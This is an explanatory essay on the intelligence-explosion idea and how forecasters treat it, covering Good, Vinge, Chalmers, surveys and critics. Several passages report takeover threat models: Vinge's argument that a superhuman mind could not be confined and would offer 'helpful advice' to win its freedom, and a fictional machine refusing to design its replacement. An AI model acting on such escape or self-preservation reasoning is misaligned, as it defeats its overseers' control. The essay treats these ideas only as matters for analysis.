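# Do technology forecasters take a rapid rise in machine intelligence seriously?

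## The claim, the forecasters, and what "mainstream" would mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which machine intelligence advances much faster than before because machines are improving machines. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later popularised a related idea, the technological singularity. The leading AI companies now openly aim to automate their own research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) urged governments to prepare for such a period. Its 22 signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether technology forecasters share the concern depends a good deal on the exact claim they are asked to agree with.

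### Explosion, self-improvement, singularity

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI speeding up AI progress so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. AI systems take over a growing share of the research and development (R&D) that produces AI systems, which in effect enlarges the research staff. The larger staff builds better systems, and those enlarge the staff again. Feedback of this sort is old, since better chips have long run better chip-design software. But the share of the work that machines would do may be new, and with a larger share, each improvement speeds up more of the whole process. Several frictions slow this feedback: the easy discoveries are made first, computing power and data run short, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take time, such as training runs of three months or more.

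In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the researchers they interviewed a different definition, in which each generation of AI builds the next one faster and better, so that capabilities grow exponentially. But as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an exponential curve has a constant relative growth rate. A researcher could therefore accept exponential growth and expect only that the steady doublings of recent years will continue.

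Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Ord applies the term broadly, from cases where humans still do nearly all the work to cases where machines do all of it, and he includes loops whose gains quickly fade. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines it similarly, as AI helping with its own R&D and the improved systems helping more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use the term more narrowly in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. They apply it only to systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI R&D. (Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked and revised it.) Recursive self-improvement has already begun by Ord's definition, because AI systems help to write their successors' code,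 but it has not yet begun by RAND's.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives an intelligence explosion, and the singularity as the hypothetical end state to which the explosion leads. Someone can accept that the mechanism exists without accepting that an explosion or a singularity will follow.

### Transformative AI and the two revolutions

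Many forecasts use the term "transformative AI" instead of any of these. The phrase comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

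The comparison grew out of the way the organisation chose its causes. Karnofsky thought it worth asking, for any cause, what the most significant developments in history had been and whether a development in that cause could match them. He thought first of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, because both had changed civilisation fundamentally and permanently. Applied human intelligence, in the form of new technologies and ideas, had largely driven both, so a new source of intelligence might plausibly drive a third. He thought it a mistake to dismiss another such event as unprecedented, since two had occurred in roughly the last 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300. The 2016 definition does not depend on any particular figure for how fast the world economy grew before and after each revolution.

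Since the short definition leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer one. AI would count as transformative if it met any of these conditions:

- it could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- it could do, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide;
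- it was itself the main driver of such a transition, for instance as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

He conceded that neither definition strictly implies the other. He also meant the term to be looser than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a machine with human-level ability in every area. A system that only read papers, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform the world even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities.

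The loose definition of transformative AI causes problems. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raises the objection that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of, and Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, admitted that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The larger problem for this report is that transformative AI could arrive through decades of gradual adoption, without an intelligence explosion. AI could also improve very fast inside a company before the outside economy showed much change.

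### Four claims in one

What people call belief in an intelligence explosion is really a bundle of four claims:

1. Parity: machines will match humans at most intellectual work.
2. Timing: this will happen within decades.
3. Acceleration: progress in machine intelligence will then speed up sharply.
4. Danger: the result could be catastrophic.

Ines Moreau, an invented forecaster, works in the foresight unit of a transport ministry. She is 95 percent sure that machines will reach parity at some point, with even odds by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2056. If parity comes by 2056, she gives an intelligence explosion only a 15 percent chance, because she expects experiments and factories to set the pace. If the explosion happens, she puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five. Her probability of an intelligence explosion on this path is therefore 9 percent (0.60 × 0.15), and her probability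 of an explosion that ends in catastrophe is just under 2 percent. A journalist could class her as a believer or a sceptic, depending on whether the question was about human-level machines or an intelligence explosion.

The claims are less tightly linked than her multiplication suggests. Chan and colleagues think that AI companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is largely digital, has clear measures of success, and is an area where the companies have unmatched data. In that case, acceleration could begin before parity. There could also be danger without acceleration, since Sarma and colleagues observe that systems well short of general intelligence might pose serious risks in computer security or biology. And an acceleration might go well, bringing medical cures forward by years or decades.

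Real people mix the claims as freely as Moreau does. The 25 AI researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in August and September 2025 agreed that recursive improvement is possible but disagreed about when it might come and how to govern it. Academics doubted explosive growth more than researchers at the leading companies did. Yet 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so some of the worry must come from people with no settled view on speed. These proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the interviewers invited 182 people and found some of the 25 by searching for authors who had written on "recursive self-improvement" or "intelligence explosion". Sarma and colleagues describe two further combinations. "Economic skeptics" may expect human-level AI soon and still expect it to change the economy slowly.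 Others think a decade or more might separate machines that can do all AI research from machines far beyond human ability, because hardware, data or hard theoretical problems would slow progress.

### Who forecasts technology, and how

Technology forecasting became a discipline after the Second World War, when the American government wanted to know which technologies would matter militarily. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) sorts its methods into judgement, extrapolation of trends, models, and scenarios and simulations. The study began in a way typical of official foresight, when two US defence offices asked the Council for guidance on a system to forecast disruptive technologies, partly to get longer warning of them. Government foresight offices of this kind use all four types of method and commonly cover many technologies at once,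 so AI shares space with energy, medicine and weapons.

In trend extrapolation, the forecaster takes a measured series, such as the processing power of computers, asks what has driven it, and extends the line. If the technology is nearing saturation, the forecaster uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. The National Research Council warns that the result may fail if the drivers change. This is a serious weakness in forecasting an intelligence explosion, which would break the trend and whose driver, machines doing the research, is mostly missing from the historical data.

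Delphi researchers question experts instead. The RAND Corporation developed the method after the war to avoid the faults of committees, where a loud member can sway the rest and groups drift into agreement. Organisers send out a questionnaire asking for answers and reasons, then return an anonymous summary to the participants, who may revise their answers. They repeat this for a preset number of rounds, or until the group reaches a consensus or the answers stop changing. The group's forecast is usually the median. Some critics quoted by the National Research Council think the pressure towards consensus suppresses valuable information. For example, if six members of a panel of forty expected an intelligence explosion, the median would not show it.

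AI researchers' forecasts come mostly from surveys, in which each person answers without seeing the others' replies. The researchers know the technology, and surveyors can repeat the same questions over the years. But enthusiasts may be more likely to take part, small changes in wording can change the answers a lot, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human-level AI. Karnofsky also complained in 2016 that respondents seemed to answer off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts they could investigate.

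Forecasting tournaments provide the missing track record, at least for short-range questions. Organisers pose questions that events will settle by a stated date, participants give probabilities and revise them as news comes in, and a scoring rule rewards those who gave high probabilities to what then happened. People who do unusually well over many questions are called superforecasters. Websites such as Metaculus work similarly but are open to anyone, and participants in prediction markets bet money. But nobody can yet score forecasts of events decades away. Sarma and colleagues add that a platform needs a criterion it can check, which narrows "human-level AI" to something easier and probably makes the platform's forecast dates earlier.

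Economists tend to model progress with equations for how researchers, computing power and existing ideas produce new ideas, then look for the conditions under which growth speeds up. So they conclude only that progress accelerates if research responds to effort in a particular way. They also tend to forecast when a capability shows up in the economy rather than when it first exists. Sarma and colleagues write that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right.

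Scenario writers describe a possible course of events in detail, often without giving a probability. The practice dates back to the 1950s and spread widely in the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies—Report 2* (2010). Planners use scenarios to find where existing plans would fail. A scenario's author may think it likely, or merely possible and badly neglected.

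### Three tests of "mainstream"

Forecasters' methods differ so much that counting how many believe in a rapid rise would mean little. Three tests are more informative, and all of them should concern acceleration in particular.

If a foresight study doesn't ask about machines that improve machines, we can tell that its organisers didn't think the question worth including, but not how its panel would have answered. An idea that professional forecasters leave off their questionnaires for decades is hardly mainstream among them, whatever they say in private.

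The meaning of a forecaster's probability depends on the period it covers and any condition attached, as Moreau's 15 percent and 9 percent show. There is no natural threshold for taking a possibility seriously. Karnofsky held, with moderate confidence, that the chance of transformative AI within 20 years was "nontrivial", by which he meant at least 10 percent. A panel that gave an intelligence explosion a 20 percent chance would not expect one, but it would be treating it as an ordinary possibility.

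One test of whether forecasters take a rapid rise in machine intelligence seriously is whether they recommend acting on it. The National Research Council argues that nobody can know in advance whether a forecast is accurate, so a better measure of success is what decision makers can do with it. People can have reason to act on a possibility without thinking it likely. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing that one is likely, and for Karnofsky a 10 percent chance was an important reason to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. A forecaster might also think an acceleration probable and recommend nothing, because she expects it to go well or sees no useful step to take.

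News reports usually leave all of this out and give only a median date. The best-known example comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2047 date is an estimate of when machines will reach that level, and it doesn't measure whether the researchers expect progress to accelerate.

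The researchers asked about acceleration separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance to explosive technological progress within two years of HLMI, and put the chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct at between 41 and 60 percent. Nobody could work out either answer from the 2047 date, since a colleague of Moreau's might share her date of 2050 and put the chance of acceleration at 70 percent.

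The median date for HLMI is not very firm. When the surveyors asked about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for HLMI, which had itself been 2060 a year before, as Sarma and colleagues recount. A forecast also does not imply a particular course of action, since a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same date may weigh security against innovation differently and so make different choices.

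## I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion", but most of the paper is about the brain. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. He expected engineers to need a theory of how neurons might store words and meanings before they could build a machine much cleverer than people, so he worked one out. He drafted the paper in 1963, and it appeared two years later in *Advances in Computers*. The argument for an explosion takes up a single paragraph near the beginning, where he remarks that people seldom make the point outside science fiction.

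### The argument in four steps

The paragraph comes down to this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, which would set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.
4. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

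By definition, an ultraintelligent machine would design machines better than people do, but Good's argument also requires that it can design one better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning in *The Singularity*. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it can design a machine better than any that people can design, then it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, as long as extra intelligence makes it a better designer, which Good took for granted. He also did not say how much better each machine would be or how long it would take to build, although an explosion depends on both.

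The definition also doesn't cover the step from a machine that matches people to one that far surpasses them. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with human intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by having children. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but he gave no evidence for that figure. Good (1962) had argued earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The equivalent of a human baby would then probably cost many times as much, and the equivalent of a baby Newton only a small percentage more.

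A machine might also refuse to design its replacement, as one did in a science fiction story because it did not want to lose its job. Good thought that people could get round this by letting the machine improve itself gradually with new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

Good's proviso about docility assumes that the machine might be willing to explain how to control it, not that its builders would already know. People who quote the paragraph often leave the proviso out, which makes the line about the last invention sound like a promise of leisure. Chalmers's own quotation stops just before the proviso.

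### Butler, Turing and von Neumann

The idea that machines might overtake people was a century old by then. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, "Darwin among the Machines", in a New Zealand newspaper. He compared the development of machinery with evolution and concluded that human beings were creating their own successors. His novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that destroyed its newer machines after reading a treatise making a similar argument. But in Butler's letter the machines improve because people keep improving them.

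Turing referred to *Erewhon* in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He said we should expect them to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list the lecture among the early discussions of an intelligence explosion. Turing did predict a rapid rise, but he expected it because machines would learn from each other, and he did not suggest in the lecture that they would design better machines.

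The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, after von Neumann's death, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published a recollection, quoted by Chalmers, of a conversation about the ever-accelerating progress of technology. This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge took von Neumann to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Ulam's sentence supports that reading because it doesn't mention intelligent machines.

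These three lack the feedback loop, which Good had described before 1965. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) told an audience at IBM that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In the 1962 essay he defined "explosive" development as far faster than had ever occurred in any science, and imagined medicine making giant strides every month. He was writing there about what the machines would discover, whereas his later term, "intelligence explosion", refers to the machines themselves.

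### The machine's value, design and date

Good's 1965 paper opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not say exactly what threatened humanity, though he suggested that machines might solve problems created by "microbes and men" as well as problems the machines themselves would create.

Good also estimated the machine's value. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100 billion. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine must be worth far more, and he suggested a "megakeynes", a million times as much, because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a millikeynes, or about £100 million, on building it. A megakeynes is a billion times that amount, so even a tiny chance of success would seem to justify the spending. But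 he added that the machine's value could be negative, because humanity might become redundant. The same multiplier then applies to the possible loss, so the calculation no longer shows that the machine is worth building.

Most of the paper is about how to build an ultraintelligent machine. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that the brain represents a thing by a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together. In Good's version, an assembly dominates the cortex for about half a second and often stands for a word or familiar phrase. When the assembly fatigues, it leaves behind "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups that typically stay active for about ten seconds. Two words are associated largely because their assemblies share subassemblies, and the meaning of a statement consists of the subassemblies it leaves active.

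Good thought meaning saved the brain a great deal of storage. If people can express every proposition in a hundred ways, then linking two propositions by their wordings takes 10,000 links (100 × 100), while linking them by their meanings takes one. A machine would need to save storage in the same way, so it would have to work with meanings too. It would also need millions of units working at once. Good imagined a very large artificial neural network, perhaps wired together by microscopic radio transmitters, that could use an ordinary computer. Its instructors would teach it much as they would a child, partly by reward and punishment. Today's AI systems are also large neural networks, trained partly by reinforcement.

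The subassembly theory of the brain bears only on whether and when anyone could build the first machine, not on what would happen afterwards. Good declined to guess what principles later machines would use. Someone could therefore reject the whole theory and still accept his argument for an explosion.

Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. In 1962 he had guessed 1978. Both dates passed without such a machine, and in 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Good had clearly underestimated how hard the engineering would be. His claim about what an ultraintelligent machine would do remained untested, because none existed.

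### "Survival" becomes "extinction"

In 1998 Good took back the opening sentence, though not in print. He did so in a third-person biography of himself, written for the IEEE Computer Society, an engineers' association that had given him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked for one. Nobody read it out at the ceremony. Years later his assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, who describes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*.

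In the passage Barrat quotes, Good described his opening sentence as a product of the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. We have only Barrat's quotation of this unpublished note, but he quotes it directly, its source is known, and its meaning is hard to mistake.

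The change was smaller than it sounds, because Good had already told his IBM audience in 1959 that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to extermination, depending on how the machines handled it. In 1962 he was still optimistic about politics. He wanted a single machine under United Nations control, and thought that if America and Russia each built one, the two would presumably hold a summit conference and decide to merge. By 1998 he had lost that optimism and was more worried about the danger, but nothing in the 1998 passage withdraws his prediction of an explosion.

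### Chalmers's reconstruction

Academics mostly ignored the argument for decades. Chalmers found that people had discussed it largely on internet forums, in popular books and at privately organised workshops, and suspected that its speculative flavour had put scholars off. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, observed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that people outside mainstream AI had debated the singularity more than people inside it. Some in the field disapproved. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) cites a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that regretted a tendency to dwell on radical long-term outcomes.

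Chalmers wanted to lay the argument out so that an opponent could see exactly what to deny. He distinguished human-level AI from "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", which is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
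3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each holds only if there are no "defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of will, or deliberate prevention. A nuclear war or a successful ban on the research would stop the process without refuting his argument.

He relied on two arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate it closely. The second is that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, deliberate designers should be able to as well, probably much faster. The step to AI+ depends on how people build the first system. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents can't easily improve the method to produce geniuses. A closer simulation of a brain would not be more intelligent either. But if engineers build human-level AI by machine learning, they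 can probably improve the learning algorithm and train for longer.

The final premise contains Good's feedback loop. Chalmers imagined a series of machines, each designed by the one before and significantly more intelligent than its designer. If every machine in the series can produce such a successor, the series must eventually reach AI++. This requires what he called the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He thought this was the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising one for an opponent to attack.

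His version allows more time than the word "explosion" suggests. He meant within centuries by "before long" and within decades by "soon after". The proportionality thesis alone does not make progress accelerate. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and takes the same time to design, intelligence only grows at a steady exponential rate. For the rate to rise, the percentage gains must increase or each generation must take less time to design.

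Chalmers expected them to get shorter because the machines would run on fast hardware. Earlier, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, had supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of research as the researchers experience them. Once the researchers are computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings take only four years. Chalmers pointed out that physics rules out infinitely many doublings, but computers could still get much faster before reaching physical limits.

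### How fast the returns fall

The dispute over Good's argument is mainly about the proportionality thesis. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* recast it as an economic question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence in making more intelligence. Most early critics focused on other issues. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the thesis.

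If intelligence rises by 10 percent per generation, it grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers also considered a case in which the gains halve each time (10 percent, then 5, then 2.5). The total gain then never exceeds about 21 percent. But if each gain is only 2 percent smaller than the one before (10 percent, then 9.8, then 9.6), intelligence still ends up at about 130 times its starting level. Refuting Good therefore requires showing that returns diminish quickly.

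Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks they probably would. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. His most direct evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for each billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years, in line with Moore's law, only because companies put many more people and much more money into research. The productivity of that research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014. Replacing human researchers with machines would not help, he argues, because the easier problems are solved first and those that remain would be harder for machines too.

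The history of chips can also support Good's argument. Research became much less productive, but the doublings continued because the research effort grew fast enough to make up for it. Machines that do research would increase that effort, perhaps enormously. An intelligence explosion would then depend on whether the effort grows faster than the problems get harder, which economists have tried to model mathematically. Thorstad is right that nobody can assume the effort will grow that fast.

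His next objection is that bottlenecks would limit the speed-up. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast but the remaining tenth cannot speed up, the whole can become at most ten times faster. In AI research the slow tenth might be mining, building chip factories or generating power. This is a strong argument against unlimited growth, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of progress into one, which might satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion.

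Thorstad also argues that machine intelligence has grown far more slowly than hardware capacity. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which he expects most people to find absurd. He cites research showing that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

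This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go players are rated on the Elo scale, on which every 400-point lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A steady climb in rating points is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had foreseen that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is almost certainly another, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. He proposed using only measures that match our intuitions about intelligence, but our intuitions about machine intelligence are vague. Walsh also raised the problem of measurement, according to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). The problem counts against anyone who claims to know the shape of the growth curve, including those sceptical of an intelligence explosion.

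Walsh accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence, but he thinks runaway improvement is improbable. His favourite reason is that its defenders confuse the intelligence to do a task with the ability to improve one's intelligence at that task. A machine could become superb at medicine without becoming any better at designing machines. Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Chalmers's main evidence, which is that a small difference in ability between Turing and an average person allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. The example also comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

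Chalmers has a good answer to the confusion Walsh describes. His argument works without general intelligence, as long as some ability, such as programming, helps its possessor create systems with more of the same ability. Other abilities would also rise if they are correlated with it. Current worries about AI systems that do AI research take this form. On this version of the argument, however, it is no longer obvious what else would improve. Chalmers thought the correlation more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. Neither his answer nor Turing's example shows that returns will be sustained.

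Walsh and his critics disagree less about diminishing returns than their titles suggest. Walsh observes that a machine might improve itself infinitely many times and still never pass some fixed level of intelligence. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who answered him in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), also expects returns to diminish quickly after an early phase of easy gains. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, another AI researcher, distinguishes an intelligence singularity, meaning infinite intelligence in a finite time, from an intelligence explosion, meaning a rapid increase far beyond the human level. Any upper limit on intelligence would rule out a singularity, but it would rule out an explosion only if it were near the human level. Good had considered the possibility of an upper limit in 1962 and thought it unlikely.

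Thorstad doubts a very ambitious version of the claim, in which intelligence grows exponentially or faster until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model he attributes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad does not call such growth physically impossible, but he considers it so implausible that its defenders need much better evidence than they have given. He allows that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Someone could therefore accept all of his objections and still expect several years of AI progress to happen in a few months, because that would require returns to hold up for far less time than the growth he doubts.

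## Vernor Vinge's singularity and the extrapolation of trends

Vernor Vinge saw the singularity partly as a problem for novelists like himself. He recalled in 2001 that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He had thought that if anyone built a machine with human-level intelligence, the world would very soon change in ways people could not know, because the new ideas would no longer come from them. He then wrote a 900-word piece for the magazine *Omni*, published in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry quotes a passage in which he compares the transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He thought science fiction writers already felt the difficulty, because they had to include an intervening nuclear war to set a story more than a century ahead in a world that readers could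 still follow.

### The 1993 forecast

Ten years later Vinge developed the idea in a paper for a NASA symposium. *The Coming Technological Singularity* describes four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- a computer might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- a large computer network might "wake up", together with its users;
- people might work so closely with computers that they counted as superhuman;
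- biologists might improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades. Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because of that trend. An acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

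Vinge knew that a hardware trend may show when computers will be as powerful as a brain, but not when anyone will know how to program one to think. He expected many false starts with the software, so that intelligent machines would arrive only after the hardware was well ahead of the brain. No one knew how far the hardware had to go, either. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which might make the gap ten billionfold. Vinge wrote that if this second minority was right, there might never be a singularity. Hardware would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of ever more complex machines.

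Vinge expected progress to become much faster if greater-than-human intelligence did arrive. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, but people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before they try it. He thought minds that could run such simulations at far higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from animals. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

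### What Vinge added to Good

Vinge quoted Good's paragraph and thought Good had captured the runaway process but avoided its most disturbing consequences. He argued that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge's argument also relies less on Good's feedback loop. He saw no reason why superhuman minds would not create still more intelligent ones in less and less time, but his singularity begins with the first superhuman mind, however it comes about. A genetic treatment that made people vastly more intelligent would start it even if no computer ever improved itself.

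Good and Vinge both gave dates, but Vinge gave an earliest and a latest year and based them on a trend that others could check. He departed further from Good in claiming that what followed would be unpredictable. Good was willing to imagine what would come after an intelligence explosion, whereas Vinge described the singularity as a point where "our models must be discarded". In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, recorded by Elon University, he said that things beyond it were "completely unknowable".

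Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) argued about this on a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. People often said that we could no more understand much greater minds than an insect can understand us. Hal Finney, a programmer, replied that insects predict people quite well in the ways that matter to insects. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. We might likewise predict a few simple things about minds much greater than ours. Finney's point seems right. Vinge himself did not keep strictly to his own rule. He admitted that he liked to speculate about life after the singularity, usually after acknowledging that he had no business doing so.

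In the same exchange, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. The economist Robin Hanson complained that this meant only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and left Vinge's claims about timing and speed undefended. Hanson, who also studied how growth rates had changed over human history, doubted that faster processors would bring much faster progress. He argued that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while brain speed stayed the same, but hardly at all over the past century, when computers became enormously faster.

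Hanson's complaint shows that the reduced claim includes little about acceleration. Someone could accept both of Vinge's points and still expect progress after the singularity to be strange but not especially fast.

### Preventing it, or joining it

Vinge thought that if the singularity was possible, it would happen. He argued that even if every government feared it, each advance in automation gives such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else made the advance first. He assumed that rivals could not agree on limits and enforce them. This was a political judgement for which he gave little evidence, since the only bans he mentioned came from fiction.

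He was equally doubtful that a superhuman machine could be confined. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in their houses by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoners, and he thought they would surely find "helpful advice" to give that led to their freedom. He called a mind that was like a human's but much faster "weakly superhuman". A strongly superhuman mind would be better as well as faster, and he suggested that running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years might not produce a single human insight. Engineers might instead build rules into the machine, but he expected strict rules to make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines without them.

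Vinge was more hopeful about what he called intelligence amplification, which means using computers to improve people's abilities instead of building a separate mind. He thought it was very probably the easier route, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. He proposed letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, building displays that would let people guide a machine's search, and connecting computers to nerves. Of the projects he discussed, he thought the internet was advancing fastest and might lead to the singularity before anything else.

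Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would also be clearly safer, but he concluded that it only gave people more options. One of his reviewers warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that millions of years of deadly competition have shaped humans, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human.

### A future without a singularity

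Vinge was less certain than many of his readers. In 1998 he ranked a very sudden takeoff as the most likely outcome and "no Singularity" as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage complex software. In his September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change, he called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" (Vinge, 2005).

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how the singularity might fail to occur. In his scenario, programmers keep writing software by hand, and their attempts to use more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly. Customers stop paying for faster chips that nobody can use effectively, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends before reaching any physical barrier. He called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams" and joked that in 2040 elderly enthusiasts would wander around asking where the singularity was.

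Vinge described three futures that might follow: a return to nuclear confrontation, a long golden age with a smaller and richer population, and a repeating cycle of disaster and recovery. He feared that the cycle was much more plausible than the golden age, and he recommended cheap access to space so that people could settle beyond Earth.

Vinge gave the talk in a series on long-term thinking, which he said a singularity would make impractical. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome that was not a catastrophe, but this claim is weaker than it appears because he also thought many catastrophes were plausible. A questioner asked how long machines would be clever enough to exterminate people but not wise enough to keep them. Vinge answered "About four hours," according to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk.

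### How the 1993 forecast has fared

*The Coming Technological Singularity* contains two forecasts that do not quite agree. The first gave a deadline of thirty years from the symposium, or March 2023. Greater-than-human intelligence in Vinge's sense did not exist by then, so on its plain meaning that forecast was wrong. The second gave a range of 2005 to 2030, which still has four years to run. It has done better than Good's dates, but its range is also 25 years wide.

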